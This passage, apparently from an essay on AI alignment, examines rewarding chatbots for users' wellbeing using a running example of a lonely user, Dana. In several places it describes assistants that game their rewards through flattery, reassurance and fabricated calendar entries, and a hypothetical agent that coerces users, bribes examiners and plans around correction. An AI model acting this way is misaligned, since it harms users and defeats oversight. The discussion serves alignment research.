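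The *Sallatha Sutta*, an early Buddhist discourse in Access to Insight's translation, compares an untrained person in pain to a man hit by two darts. The first is the bodily pain, and the second is the grief and resentment he adds to it. A trained person feels only the first. The *Salla Sutta*, also from Access to Insight, similarly says that mourning harms the mourner and doesn't bring back the dead: "If any benefit is gained by lamenting, the wise would do it."

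Acceptance and commitment therapy (ACT) is a related modern approach. Its therapists teach anxious patients to feel anxiety fully instead of fighting it. They also teach patients to reduce the influence of a painful thought, for example by repeating it aloud until they notice only the sound.

However, these traditions approve of contentment only when it comes about in certain ways. In the discourse on the two darts, the untrained person knows no escape from pain except pleasure, and so comes to crave pleasure. The trained person understands "according to facts" how feelings arise and end. A chatbot that distracts people with pleasant talk would give them the untrained person's escape. The aim is also not always to feel better. In *The Challenge of Pain* (2018), the Buddhist monk and scholar Bhikkhu Anālayo describes some unpleasant feelings as commendable.

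In the Abhaya Sutta, also on Access to Insight, a prince asks the Buddha whether he would ever say something unwelcome. The Buddha asks what the prince would do if the baby on his lap had a piece of gravel in its mouth. The prince says he would take it out, even if that drew blood. The Buddha answers that he says only what is true and beneficial, at the right time, whether or not people will like it. An assistant rewarded for how people feel after a reply would have no such rule, because the reward depends on whether the reply pleased them.

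The Stoics didn't recommend putting up with problems people can easily fix, either. When a man complains that his nose runs, Epictetus replies that he has hands to wipe it with. ACT makes a similar distinction. According to *The Six Core Processes of ACT*, by the Association for Contextual Behavioral Science, people learn to accept private experiences such as anxiety, and acceptance is "not an end in itself" but a way to act on their values. An ACT therapist might help Dana go to the walking group while still nervous. Her anxiety rating might not fall at all, so a reward based on that rating would score the therapy as a failure.

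Stoics and objective-list theorists still disagree about which changes of mind count as improvements. If Dana came to believe, after careful thought, that a good life doesn't require friends, a Stoic could say that she was better off, while most objective-list theorists would say that she still lacked something. But Stoics also distinguish true judgements from soothing ones, so neither side thinks that a change of mind is an improvement just because it is comforting.

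### Better moods can change circumstances

A third argument is that mood and circumstances can't be separated because each affects the other. Happier people tend to have better jobs, but this could be because good jobs make people happy, so experiments provide better evidence that mood affects circumstances.

Andrew Oswald, Eugenio Proto and Daniel Sgroi (2015) made randomly chosen people happier, for example with a comedy clip, and then paid them to add up numbers. They reported that these people were about 12% more productive than the comparison groups. Clement Bellet, Jan-Emmanuel De Neve and George Ward (2024) studied call-centre workers at the British company BT, using local weather as a source of chance variation in their mood. When the workers were happier, they made more calls per hour and turned more of them into sales, but their attendance didn't change.

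These are short-term effects. In 2020, Victoria Baranov and colleagues reported on a trial of psychotherapy for mothers in rural Pakistan who had been depressed around the time they gave birth. Seven years later, mothers offered the therapy had more control over household spending and invested more in their children than the control group. By contrast, Johannes Haushofer and colleagues (2020) compared psychotherapy with cash payments in rural Kenya, among people they hadn't selected for distress. A year later, the cash had improved people's finances and psychological wellbeing, but the therapy had no measurable effect on either.

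One of the largest sleep trials tested causation in the opposite direction. Daniel Freeman and colleagues (2017) treated insomnia in university students and found that their depression also eased. Cheng and colleagues' experiments with affirming chatbots suggest that feeling justified can also damage relationships.

Mood evidently can change circumstances, so an assistant that cheers Dana up may be helping her in other ways. But this argument depends on the distinction between mood and circumstances that it is meant to remove. To find out whether a better mood led to more sales or more control over money, the researchers had to measure sales and spending separately from mood. The argument is a reason to value a better mood when it improves someone's circumstances, and separate measurements are a way to check whether it did.

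### There is no neutral conversation

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) lists adaptation, drift, learning, reflection and volition among the ways people's preferences change. Most of these can happen in any conversation. If Dana mentions an empty weekend, the assistant influences her whether it suggests the walking group, suggests a film, or changes the subject. We cannot compare her with a Dana who was not influenced, so one might conclude that nobody can tell whether the assistant distorted her outlook.

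In their paper on manipulation, Carroll and colleagues explain why the obvious baseline, a person's initial state, doesn't work. Using it means counting any large change as harmful, even though people change anyway and a news service should change what its readers believe.

This shows that influence is unavoidable, but it doesn't show that all influence is equally good. Every diet affects health, and some diets are still better than others. Carroll and colleagues also cite a definition under which an action harms someone if that person would have been better off, on balance, without it. This requires comparing the action with what would have happened instead, which doesn't have to be neutral. A developer can compare two replies that the assistant might actually have given.

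Training already works by comparison. If comfort leaves Dana at 7 and help leaves her at 6, their effects are +3 and +2 against a baseline of 4, or +2 and +1 against a baseline of 5. Comfort ranks higher either way, because subtracting the same number from both doesn't change their order. So if the ratings put the two in the wrong order, a better baseline wouldn't correct it. The choice of baseline does matter for a rule that caps the total change in a person, like the one Kanwal and Tran propose.

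### Five cases

The arguments look stronger in some cases than in others. Suppose that, at different times,

- Dana's father dies, and a counsellor helps her accept it
- she has been depressed for months, and takes an antidepressant
- she writes down three things she is grateful for every evening
- her boyfriend humiliates her in front of his friends, and the assistant tells her that every couple has problems
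- she talks to the assistant from morning to night and always feels calm, although she has lost her job and her friends.

The Stoic and Buddhist argument is strongest for the death, since nothing will bring her father back. Even so, most people wouldn't want to be over a parent's death within days. The *Salla Sutta* is stricter, comparing the wise person's sorrow to a piece of cotton that the wind blows away.

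The antidepressant acts on Dana's mood without giving her any reason to feel better, so a rule against influences that bypass people's reasoning would forbid it. That seems wrong, because her misery is a large part of her problem, and relief may also help her sleep and work.

Gratitude exercises can do some good. In 2003 Robert Emmons and Michael McCullough reported that students who listed things they were grateful for each week for ten weeks felt better about their lives than students who listed hassles. If Dana has been overlooking what is good in her life, the exercise makes her judgement more accurate. But if the damp in her flat is making her ill, the exercise may delay her writing to the landlord.

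A four-year study of 251 new marriages bears on the reassurance about her boyfriend. In more troubled marriages, spouses who explained away a partner's bad behaviour were more satisfied at any one time, but their satisfaction then fell faster. In healthier marriages, the same habit helped. Later research suggested that the difference arises partly because thinking less kindly of a partner can help people face and deal with serious problems. The spouses weren't randomly assigned to make excuses, so other differences between them may explain some of this. But if the pattern is causal, using an early survey as the reward would favour reassurance in the same relationships where it later does harm.

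The assistant could comfort Dana without excusing her boyfriend, for instance by saying that the evening sounded painful. But users may not notice the difference between comfort and agreement. Anderson and colleagues describe reports of people with delusions who took ordinary supportive language as confirmation of their beliefs.

None of the arguments gives much support to the endless pleasant conversation. Dana has relief but loses nearly everything else. Her calm hasn't improved her circumstances or come from understanding them, and almost any other way of spending the day would be better. A hedonist would have to approve if the calm lasted and nothing else could make her happier over her life. Anderson and colleagues cite a report of a somewhat similar case, in which a user's sleep and eating deteriorated over days of continuous conversation while the chatbot kept reinforcing a sense of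 progress and urgency.

### Looking at the influence instead of the feeling

Several accounts accept that feeling better and living better overlap, and draw the line elsewhere. The AI safety researcher Nora Ammann bases it on the process by which a person's values change. In *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* (2023), Ammann argues that people's values are malleable, that some changes to them are legitimate and others aren't, and that AI systems should neither cause the illegitimate changes nor prevent the legitimate ones. An assistant that held Dana to her January standards forever could therefore fail as badly as one that lowered them.

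Ammann asks how a change in someone's preferences came about, because the change also alters the standards the person would use to judge the result. In one example, a man is bored by jazz but suspects that he is missing something, and listens for weeks until he loves it. In another, a woman comes to love jazz after joining a cult that uses drugs and coercive persuasion. Both end up with the same taste, so the problem in the second case must be the process. Ammann proposes asking how far the person directed the change and could have slowed, stopped or redirected it. Someone who loves jazz because a recommendation algorithm kept showing them videos about it falls in between.

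The test rules out some changes that people would be glad of afterwards. Ammann accepts this in order to avoid worse changes. A harder problem is that the assistant could gradually remove Dana's wish to close the app, so that she never closes it even though she is always free to.

The process also matters to developers who only want to learn what people value. *Moral Change or Noise?* notes that people may construct a preference while answering questions about it. If so, their later answers reflect better-formed views.

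On another account, the right response depends on whether the problem could have been solved. It is appropriate to help someone accept a death, but a person living in a damp flat should get practical help. This is the simplest of the tests, but most problems are neither hopeless nor easy to solve. Dana, for example, could leave her boyfriend tomorrow if she had somewhere to go.

A third looks at what the person asked for. Franklin and colleagues argue that people have preferences about both what they end up wanting and how their preferences change. Dana might be happy to care less about promotion but still object if subliminal messages caused the change. If she had earlier asked the assistant to act as a coach and challenge her, that would favour a blunter answer. But a request can't settle everything, since people in bad relationships often ask for the reassurance that keeps them there.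 Anderson and colleagues add that the right role can change partway through a conversation, for example when a user mentions losing sleep, and that current systems have little ability to adapt.

A final test is whether the influencer profits from the change. Carroll and colleagues report that some definitions of manipulation require a benefit to the manipulator. This test is hard to apply to a wellbeing reward, because the assistant earns reward from every rise in Dana's rating, including the rises that do her good. A more useful test is whether the influencer would gain even if the change did Dana no good. A company that charges by use would gain if Dana stayed in every night to talk. But bad advice can also come from someone who gains nothing, such as a mother who urges her daughter to put up with a cruel husband.

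The table applies these tests to Dana's cases.

| Case | Does Dana control the process? | Could the problem be solved another way? | Did she ask for it? | Does the influencer profit from the change itself? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting her father's death | Yes | No | Yes | No, if the counsellor's fee is fixed |
| Antidepressant | She chooses whether to take it, not how it works | Perhaps, with therapy | Yes | The manufacturer does |
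| Gratitude exercise | Yes | Depends on what is wrong | Perhaps | No, if she got it from a library book |
| Reassurance about her boyfriend | Partly | Often, by confronting or leaving him | Often | Yes, if the company charges by use |
| Endless pleasant talk | Less and less | Yes | At most at the beginning | Yes, if the company charges by use |

All the tests favor the first case and count against the last. They give mixed results for the cases in between, and there is no obvious rule for deciding which test should take priority.

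### Why a blurred middle doesn't remove the difference

Suppose 101 people are in Dana's position. The first has no chance of making friends where she lives, the second has a 1% chance, and so on up to the last, who is certain to make friends if she tries. Helping the first to stop hoping would be kind, but persuading the last to do so would harm her. Yet nobody can say at what percentage it starts to be harmful, and a single percentage point hardly seems enough to make the difference.

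Inducing contentment and improving lives can differ even if no sharp line separates them. The argument that they can't would also prove that nobody is bald, because losing one hair never makes a person bald. Philosophers call this a sorites paradox. They disagree about which step is mistaken, but few accept the conclusion. Edmund Burke wrote in 1770 that nobody can draw a line between day and night, although light and darkness are easy enough to tell apart.

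This answers anyone who argues that there is no difference because there is no sharp line. It doesn't answer a hedonist who denies that the endless pleasant talk is bad for Dana, because the hedonist disagrees about one of the clear cases.

### A number for every case

A reward function has to return a number even for cases like the gratitude exercise, where a person could say they weren't sure. The formal objectives that Carroll and colleagues compare also score every possible course of events, including those on which thoughtful people disagree.

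Suppose raters give each conversation a value c between 0 and 1 for how far its effect was a real improvement. A developer could set a cut-off, counting a rise in Dana's rating in full if c is at least 0.5 and ignoring it otherwise. A conversation at 0.49 would get no reward, while a nearly identical one at 0.51 would get the full reward. Training would favour replies that just pass. In Williams and colleagues' therapy setting, the model learned to encourage harm by training on the borderline replies that got past the veto.

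A graded discount, like the one for satisfaction that doesn't survive a debriefing, avoids the jump:

reward = rise in rating × c

Before any weighting, comfort earns Dana's assistant 3.0 points and help earns 2.0. If help counts in full and comfort is multiplied by c = 0.6, comfort earns 1.8 and training favours help. If c is 0.7, comfort earns 2.1 and training favours comfort. Two careful raters who agree about the father's death and the endless pleasant talk could easily differ by 0.1 on comfort, which would be enough to reverse what the assistant learns.

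Small mistakes of this kind do limited harm to any one person, because the two options are close in value when c is near the point where they tie. Large mistakes are more likely if the assistant can influence c, for instance by learning to write comforting replies that look like help to raters.

The developer could also leave unclear conversations out of training instead of scoring them. If the developer left out all the comforting conversations, the update rule would compare helpful replies only with other helpful replies, and the balance between comfort and help would stay roughly where it was. That balance would depend on the model's earlier training and on what it learned from the clear cases, so the developer would still have to check what the assistant did in the unclear ones.

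Carroll and colleagues find some hope in the fact that societies still make collective decisions despite impossibility results about combining people's preferences. A similarly imperfect but acceptable rule for Dana's assistant might heavily penalise lies and excuses for cruelty, and keep differences in reward small wherever raters disagree. Over enough training, though, even a small difference could create a habit in the assistant.

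## Life outcomes as rewards

All of these schemes rely on how Dana feels or what she says about her life. A developer could instead reward the assistant when records show a change in her life, such as starting a better job, sleeping longer or passing an exam. Unlike the functional questionnaires in chatbot trials, an exam result doesn't depend on how people judge themselves, so an assistant can't raise Dana's mark just by making her feel better about the exam.

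### Silver and Sutton's grounded rewards

The best-known proposal of this kind is *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025). Silver and Sutton argue that raters' opinions limit what an AI can learn, because raters judge advice before anyone has followed it. They would use "grounded rewards", signals from the agent's environment that reflect what its actions led to. A health assistant could be rewarded for changes in a user's resting heart rate, sleep and activity, and a language tutor for exam results.

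Grounded rewards can come from people's reports as well as from instruments. Silver and Sutton count a person's report that a cake was tasty or that a headache hurts, as long as it measures a consequence of what the agent did. Their list of possible signals includes likes and pleasure as well as income and exam results. By this definition, Dana's life-satisfaction rating two weeks after a conversation is a grounded reward. The proposal therefore avoids the problem of induced contentment only when the signal records something other than her feelings.

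Developers already use such records in narrow cases. *FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains agents to make predictions and rewards them according to what happens in the real world. Those agents have little influence over the events they predict, whereas Dana's assistant must influence her life to be useful. Health apps are a closer comparison. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (2026), reinforcement learning is increasingly used to personalise apps that offer support when a person needs it. One such app, HeartSteps, suggested short walks and learned when to suggest them from how many steps people took in the next half hour. It could only choose whether to send a suggestion, so it could not learn to flatter.

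For a general assistant, Silver and Sutton would let the user set the goal. A neural network would then select and combine signals to suit it. For "improve my fitness", a simple version would be

reward = w₁ × sleep + w₂ × steps − w₃ × resting heart rate

The user would also report how satisfied they were, and the system would use those reports to adjust the weights. The agent would optimise the measured signals, while the tuning process optimised the user's feedback. In a footnote, Silver and Sutton accept that this feedback can be viewed as the agent's overall objective.

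Tuning the weights to a user's reported satisfaction makes felt contentment influence the reward again. Suppose Dana asks for help settling into the city, and the available signals include evenings out and minutes spent talking to the assistant. If she reports a satisfaction of 5 when evenings out have the most weight and 7 when conversation does, the tuning will favour conversation. If the only signals were sleep, steps and heart rate, no weights would reward conversation for its own sake, so the risk depends heavily on which signals the developer makes available. Adjusting a few weights also selects for satisfaction less strongly than training every reply on it.

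Silver and Sutton see the tuning as a safeguard. If a reward caused distress, users' feedback would lead the system to change it, much as people revise the goals they set for each other when they notice someone gaming those goals. They add that there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment".

### Forced exercise and paint shakers

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes replied that a capable agent could score well on all of these measures in ways nobody wants. In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (Byrnes, 2025), a hypothetical agent rewarded for heart rate, sleep and steps threatens to kill its user unless they exercise, drugs them to sleep, or attaches their tracker to a paint shaker. An agent rewarded for a Spanish exam result bribes or threatens the examiner.

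Byrnes thinks adding human feedback doesn't help, because the agent could also force people to give better feedback or modify them so that they do. He calls the set of possible signal weightings a "100-dimensional snake pit". If every combination of signals rewards dangerous behaviour, the system can't avoid the problem by choosing cleverly among them.

Byrnes writes about future agents that get nearly all their behaviour from reinforcement learning. He thinks today's language models differ because they inherit most of their tendencies from human writing. He grants that developers can currently switch off a misbehaving agent, change the reward and try again, but he expects this to fail once agents can foresee the correction and plan around it.

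Dana's assistant can't take the tracker off her wrist, but it could get the same result in milder ways. If the developer uses her calendar to count her evenings with friends, and the assistant manages that calendar, it could add a coffee with Priya that never took place.

People also fake tracker readings when they have a reason to. Fortune (2016) describes office workers who attached their trackers to hamster wheels, power tools, ceiling fans and dogs to win fitness contests. A dog can log 13,000 to 30,000 steps a day. When a university in southern China required students to walk 10,000 steps a day, Sixth Tone found that the rule fuelled demand for gadgets that fake steps. One student said classmates could gain 5,000 steps while napping.

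Dana would have no reason to cheat if her steps only affected how the assistant was trained, but she would if her insurer rewarded her for the same data, as some financial and insurance apps in China do. Better software can catch some of this cheating. Fortune reported in January 2016 that Sohrab Saeb and colleagues at Northwestern University had asked students to fool a tracker and then trained it on their tricks, which made it nearly 50% better. But both people and AIs can invent new tricks.

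Coercion is a harder problem than tampering because the record can be accurate. Someone whom an AI forces to run every day does take more steps. A chatbot could similarly coerce Dana by making her ashamed whenever she skipped a walk, and no improvement to the tracker would reveal it.

### Lists of what matters

A developer who wants to reward more than fitness needs a list of what makes a life go well. Governments already have several. The OECD (2026), an organisation of mostly rich countries, publishes more than 80 indicators of wellbeing. Its current measures cover eleven areas:

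- income and wealth, housing, and work and job quality
- health, knowledge and skills, and environmental quality
- safety, work-life balance, social connections and civic engagement
- subjective wellbeing, meaning how people feel about their lives.

The OECD chose its indicators in consultation with experts and relied on international measurement standards (Durand, 2015, *The OECD Better Life Initiative*). It also runs a website where people can say how much each area matters to them (Global Solutions Initiative, *Measuring Well-Being Beyond GDP*).

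These indicators describe populations, and they can go wrong as rewards for individuals. For some of its income measures, the OECD adjusts for the savings people make by living together:

adjusted income = household income / √(number of people in the household)

Suppose Dana earns 30,000 a year after tax and lives alone. If she moves in with a boyfriend who earns the same, her adjusted income rises by 41%, to 60,000 / √2, or about 42,400, although neither of them earns more than before. The adjustment is reasonable because they share the rent. But an assistant rewarded for adjusted income would have a reason to keep her in the relationship even if her boyfriend humiliated her.

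In *Flourishing Considerations for AI*, VanderWeele and Teubner (2026) apply a shorter list to chatbots, with six areas of happiness, health, meaning, character, relationships and financial security. They treat the first five as ends in themselves and financial security as a means. They suggest training language models to direct people towards these areas, and propose flourishing benchmarks for designing and evaluating AI systems. They also want chatbots to send users back to other people more often, and developers to discontinue most or all chatbots built for companionship.

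VanderWeele and Teubner concede that this involves value judgements and that any such metric will be imperfect, but they think it is better than having no meaningful guardrails. VanderWeele declares consulting fees from Gloo, a company that has developed its own flourishing benchmark.

Their list sounds more objective than Dana's life-satisfaction rating, but they measure it with a twelve-item questionnaire, two items for each area. One relationship item is "I am content with my friendships and relationships." For the financial items, people report how often they worry about their monthly expenses and about safety, food or housing. If the assistant persuaded Dana to want fewer friends and stop worrying about the rent, her scores for relationships and financial security would rise. A list of objective goods therefore protects against induced contentment only if the developer measures those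 goods in a way that doesn't depend on how Dana feels about them.

### Six indicators compared

The table compares six indicators that a developer could take from records. "Talk alone" means conversation that changes the indicator without improving the part of life it is meant to measure.

| Indicator | Can talk alone move it? | Can someone falsify the record? | How much of a good life does it cover? | Who decided that it matters? |
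|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employment | Partly, by persuading her to take or keep a bad job | Hard with payroll records | Money, routine and sometimes purpose | Governments and the OECD |
| Income | Partly, by pushing her to work longer hours | Hard for wages, easy for cash | Mostly a means to other things | Governments and the OECD |
| Sleep | Little, if a device measures it | Fairly easy, since some trackers mistake lying still for sleep | One part of health | Doctors, or the user who sets the goal |
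| Exam results | Partly, by steering her to an easier exam | Hard if someone supervises the exam | One skill | Exam boards, or the user who wants to learn |
| Time with friends | Partly, by filling her week with people she doesn't like | Easy with a calendar, harder with location data | A large part for most people | The OECD, VanderWeele and Teubner, and Nussbaum |
| Hospital visits | Yes, by persuading her not to go | Hard | Serious illness only | Health services, which often pay for them |

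Exam results do best on the first two questions, but they cover very little of a life. Time with friends covers much more, but the friendship itself is much harder to record than the hours. None of the six outcomes does well on all four questions. This seems to be more than coincidence, because the outcomes that institutions record most carefully tend to be narrow, clearly defined events.

Hospital visits are the most dangerous of the six. A fall in visits could mean that Dana is healthier, or that the assistant has convinced her that her chest pain is nothing. They are also too rare to teach an assistant much quickly. Suppose 10% of users would normally go to hospital in a year, and good advice would reduce this to 9%. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference, a developer would need roughly

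people per group = 16 × p(1 − p) / (difference)² = 16 × 0.095 × 0.905 / 0.01² ≈ 13,800

Here p is the average of the two rates. A large company could easily find that many consenting users, but the result would take a year, and by then the company would probably have replaced the model.

### Pressure on the measure

Indicators can also become unreliable once people are rewarded for changing them. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in a 1975 paper on monetary policy that statistical regularities tend to collapse when policymakers use them for control. People who go out three evenings a week may be happier than those who stay in, partly because they like the people they go out with. If the assistant fills Dana's week with acquaintances who bore her, she goes out more often, but this no longer indicates that she is happy.

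Later in the 1970s, the psychologist Donald Campbell similarly argued that relying on a social indicator for decisions also corrupts the activity it is supposed to monitor. American job training is a well-documented case. Under the Job Training Partnership Act of 1982, local agencies could earn bonuses that depended partly on how many trainees had jobs when they left the programme. The agencies had some control over the official leaving date.

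The economists Pascal Courty and Gerald Marschke found that agencies used this control. They tended to sign trainees off once they had a job, and kept unemployed trainees on the books after training ended in case they found one. The agencies could do this without forging records. Courty and Marschke also found evidence that this behaviour made the training less effective. An assistant that gives Dana four comforting conversations just before a survey exploits timing in much the same way, so replacing the survey with an employment record wouldn't remove the problem.

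### Paternalism and surveillance

Suppose Dana leaves her job to look after her mother. She earns less, sleeps less and sees her friends less. An assistant rewarded for improving these outcomes would have reason to talk her out of leaving, even if she had thought hard about the decision and would make it again. It would also encourage new parents to go back to work early and discourage people from retiring.

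Silver and Sutton suggest letting users choose their own goals, which removes much of this objection. Someone who asks for help with Spanish has little reason to object if the assistant is rewarded for improving her Spanish. This works less well for goals like "help me have a good life", because somebody still has to choose the indicators.

Another answer draws on Nussbaum's list of capabilities, which concerns what people are able to do. A developer could reward the assistant if Dana was able to see friends on a Saturday, whether or not she went. Her decision to stay at home with her mother would then not reduce the assistant's reward. But records of what people did rarely show what they could have done. The obvious way to find out is to ask Dana, but the assistant can influence her answer by changing what she believes about her opportunities.

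Collecting the records is also intrusive. To check that Dana spent an evening with friends, the developer would need her location, her messages or confirmation from her friends. Priya never agreed to let a company log her evenings to train a chatbot. Processing the data on Dana's phone and sending only a weekly total would limit what the developer learned, but it wouldn't protect Dana from a controlling boyfriend who knew her passcode.

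### Suffering without a record

Someone can go to work every day, sleep seven hours, see friends on Fridays and still dread every morning. If the assistant were rewarded only for recorded outcomes, relieving that dread would not increase its reward. Hedonists and most of their critics would consider this a serious omission.

The latest edition of the OECD's wellbeing report added measures of loneliness and physical pain, according to DevelopmentAid. Someone can be lonely in a crowded office, so researchers have to ask people about loneliness to measure it. A reward that accounts for suffering therefore needs some signal of how people feel, and the developer has to decide how to combine it with records of their life outcomes.

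### Adding the two together

The simplest way is to add them:

reward = felt gain + w × number of recorded improvements

Ten comforting conversations raise Dana's immediate rating by 3.0 points and improve nothing else. Ten helpful ones raise it by 2.0 points on average and produce four recorded improvements, assuming the records pick up every success. If w is the reward for each recorded improvement, the total reward for help is 2.0 + 4w, which exceeds the 3.0 for comfort when w is above 0.25.

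With this sum, whether help or comfort earns more also depends on the person's prospects. If w is 1, help earns more whenever it has more than a 20% chance of working. The assistant then gives practical help to people with good prospects and comfort to people whose problems can't be solved, which seems roughly right. If w is 5, the assistant would keep pressing practical help on people even when it had only a 6% chance of working.

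However, people's prospects often depend on how much money they have and where they live. An assistant trained this way could learn to find jobs for users in rich cities and console users in poor towns. The users in poor towns would then be the most likely to settle for less. The developer also has to choose w, which means deciding how many points of contentment a life outcome, such as making a new friend, is worth.

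### Crediting a felt gain only when a record improves

A stricter rule would count Dana's felt gain only if at least one recorded outcome also improved. Ten comforting conversations would then earn nothing, because her records would stay the same, while ten helpful ones would still earn 2.0 on average.

The best strategy under this rule is a mixture. With five helpful conversations, there is a 92% chance that at least one works, and any success also unlocks the reward for the five comforting ones. The average reward is

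0.92 × (5 × 0.3) + 5 × 0.2 ≈ 2.4

No other split earns more reward. An assistant that uses this split is much better than one that only comforts people, but more than half of its reward still comes from comfort.

The developer could close this gap by setting the reward to the smaller of the felt gain and the recorded gain. If each recorded improvement counts for 0.5 points, comfort adds nothing to the reward, and ten helpful conversations earn the most. The assistant also earns nothing for pushing Dana into a job she hates or adding imaginary coffees to her calendar, because the record improves but she feels no better.

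Both rules would fail people whose recorded outcomes can't improve. When Dana's father dies, a kind conversation may help her through the week without changing any record. The assistant would get a reward of zero whether it was kind or cold, so training on such conversations wouldn't teach it to be kind. It would probably apply what it had learned from other users and offer Dana tips on meeting people while she was grieving. People with a terminal illness would face the same problem.

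The rules would also fail people with depression who have never missed work, since their attendance can't improve. They would fail someone who feels enormous relief after leaving a cruel partner but loses half the household income and moves to a worse flat, and people whose gains nobody records, such as a man who makes two good friends at a chess table in the park and leaves his phone at home.

A developer could exempt users whose problems can't be solved. But if the exemption depended on what Dana said, the assistant could get more reward by convincing her that her loneliness was permanent. Someone outside the conversation, such as a doctor, would have to grant the exemption, and few doctors have time to certify that a person's loneliness can't be solved.

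A more lenient rule would reward improvements in how people feel unless their records got worse. The assistant could then earn its reward for comforting Dana after her father's death, but would lose it if she talked to it all day and lost her job and friends. The rule would still penalise the assistant when a dying patient went to hospital more often, unless the developer compared that patient with similar patients who had a different assistant. It also wouldn't solve the original problem, in which Dana was lonely in a new city. Ten comforting conversations would leave her records no worse and earn the full 3.0 points, so training would again favour comfort over help.
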